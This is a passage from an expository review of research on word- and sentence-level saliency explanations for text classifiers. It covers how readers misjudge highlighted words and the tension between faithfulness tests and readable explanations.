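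A study this small can show that hand-made segments are workable and that some experts prefer them, but not how large the preference is or whether other readers share it. The experts also said which explanation they found most helpful. That doesn't show that they understood the model better, because people often like explanations that match their expectations.

The high faithfulness score in the restaurant example is similarly limited, because users see the curves while choosing segments and can adjust the segments until the curves improve. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is also partly circular, since the explanation and the test both work by removing text.

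Choosing segments takes skill as well as time. People with machine-learning experience rated the tool's ease of use at 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, while the others rated it at 3.0. Both groups said it helped them understand the model.

### How readers misjudge highlighted words

Even accurate word scores can mislead readers. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from reviews, with each word shaded to indicate its importance to a model. The workers rated one word in each sentence from 1 to 7 for its importance to the model. The shading was random, so any consistent effect of the words themselves on the ratings had to come from the readers.

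The depth of the colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area, and then fell. Readers gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative meanings, and lower ratings to words in long sentences. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would matter. That worker was judging what ought to influence the model, although the colour already showed what did.

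The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 English speakers and real scores from integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. Word frequency had a significant effect only in the integrated gradients study, so the evidence for that bias is much weaker. Replacing the coloured background with a bar above each word removed the effect of length, since every bar has the same width, but left most of the other biases in place.

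Highlights on neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems to people. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), 100 workers rated the importance of words in shaded Wikipedia sentences. With random shading, a darkly shaded word could make the next word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, as when a dark "New" raised the rating of "York". When the two words were unrelated, a dark neighbour made a word seem less important by contrast. With shading from real SHAP scores, these effects came from the word on the right instead, so their exact pattern isn't settled.

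Jacovi and colleagues conclude that researchers should reconsider whether to present explanations word by word. Their results support treating a phrase such as "New York" as one unit, since readers partly do so already. The case for whole sentences is less clear because neither study tested them. If a large coloured area makes a word seem more important, highlighting could exaggerate the importance of long sentences even more, since sentences differ greatly in length.

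### When faithful explanations are harder to read

The words that matter most to a model are often not the ones a reader would choose. Basu and Chakraborty compared explanations with words that people had marked as the reasons for an answer. For three models, how closely an explanation matched the marked words had almost no correlation with how well it did on their test of faithfulness (below 0.04 in absolute value). With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak relationship but probably not a strong one. An explanation that looks sensible may therefore be no more faithful than one that looks strange.

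Deletion tests can also favour explanations that leave out what readers need. In *DMDIntel* (2026), integrated gradients did well on a hate speech dataset by picking out a few explicit words whose removal greatly reduced the models' accuracy. It often missed the surrounding words, which readers need to tell an insult from a quotation or a complaint about an insult. *DMDIntel* presents a rival method that highlights more of the context, so its account of this weakness may be biased, but testing the top few tokens naturally leads to this problem.

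Tests that rank inputs by score work poorly on explanations that spread credit widely, according to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026). If ten words have nearly equal scores, a little noise can reorder them and change the result of a deletion test, even though a reader would see all ten in almost the same shade. This explanation again comes from researchers whose own method did less well on such tests.

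When participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) suggested improvements to word highlights on possibly fake reviews, they asked for fewer, better-chosen highlights and for notes on why those words mattered. These notes would make an explanation easier to follow, but they would add claims about the model that the scores alone don't support.

Highlighting whole sentences gives readers context without extra notes, but it can also mislead them. Rychener and colleagues point out that highlighting only "worst" in a negative film review leaves the reader wondering what was worst, whereas highlighting its sentence shows that it was the villain, not the screenplay. The classifier in that example, however, used only weighted word frequencies, so it couldn't determine which noun "worst" described. A reader who sees the whole sentence highlighted could easily conclude,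 wrongly, that the classifier used that context.
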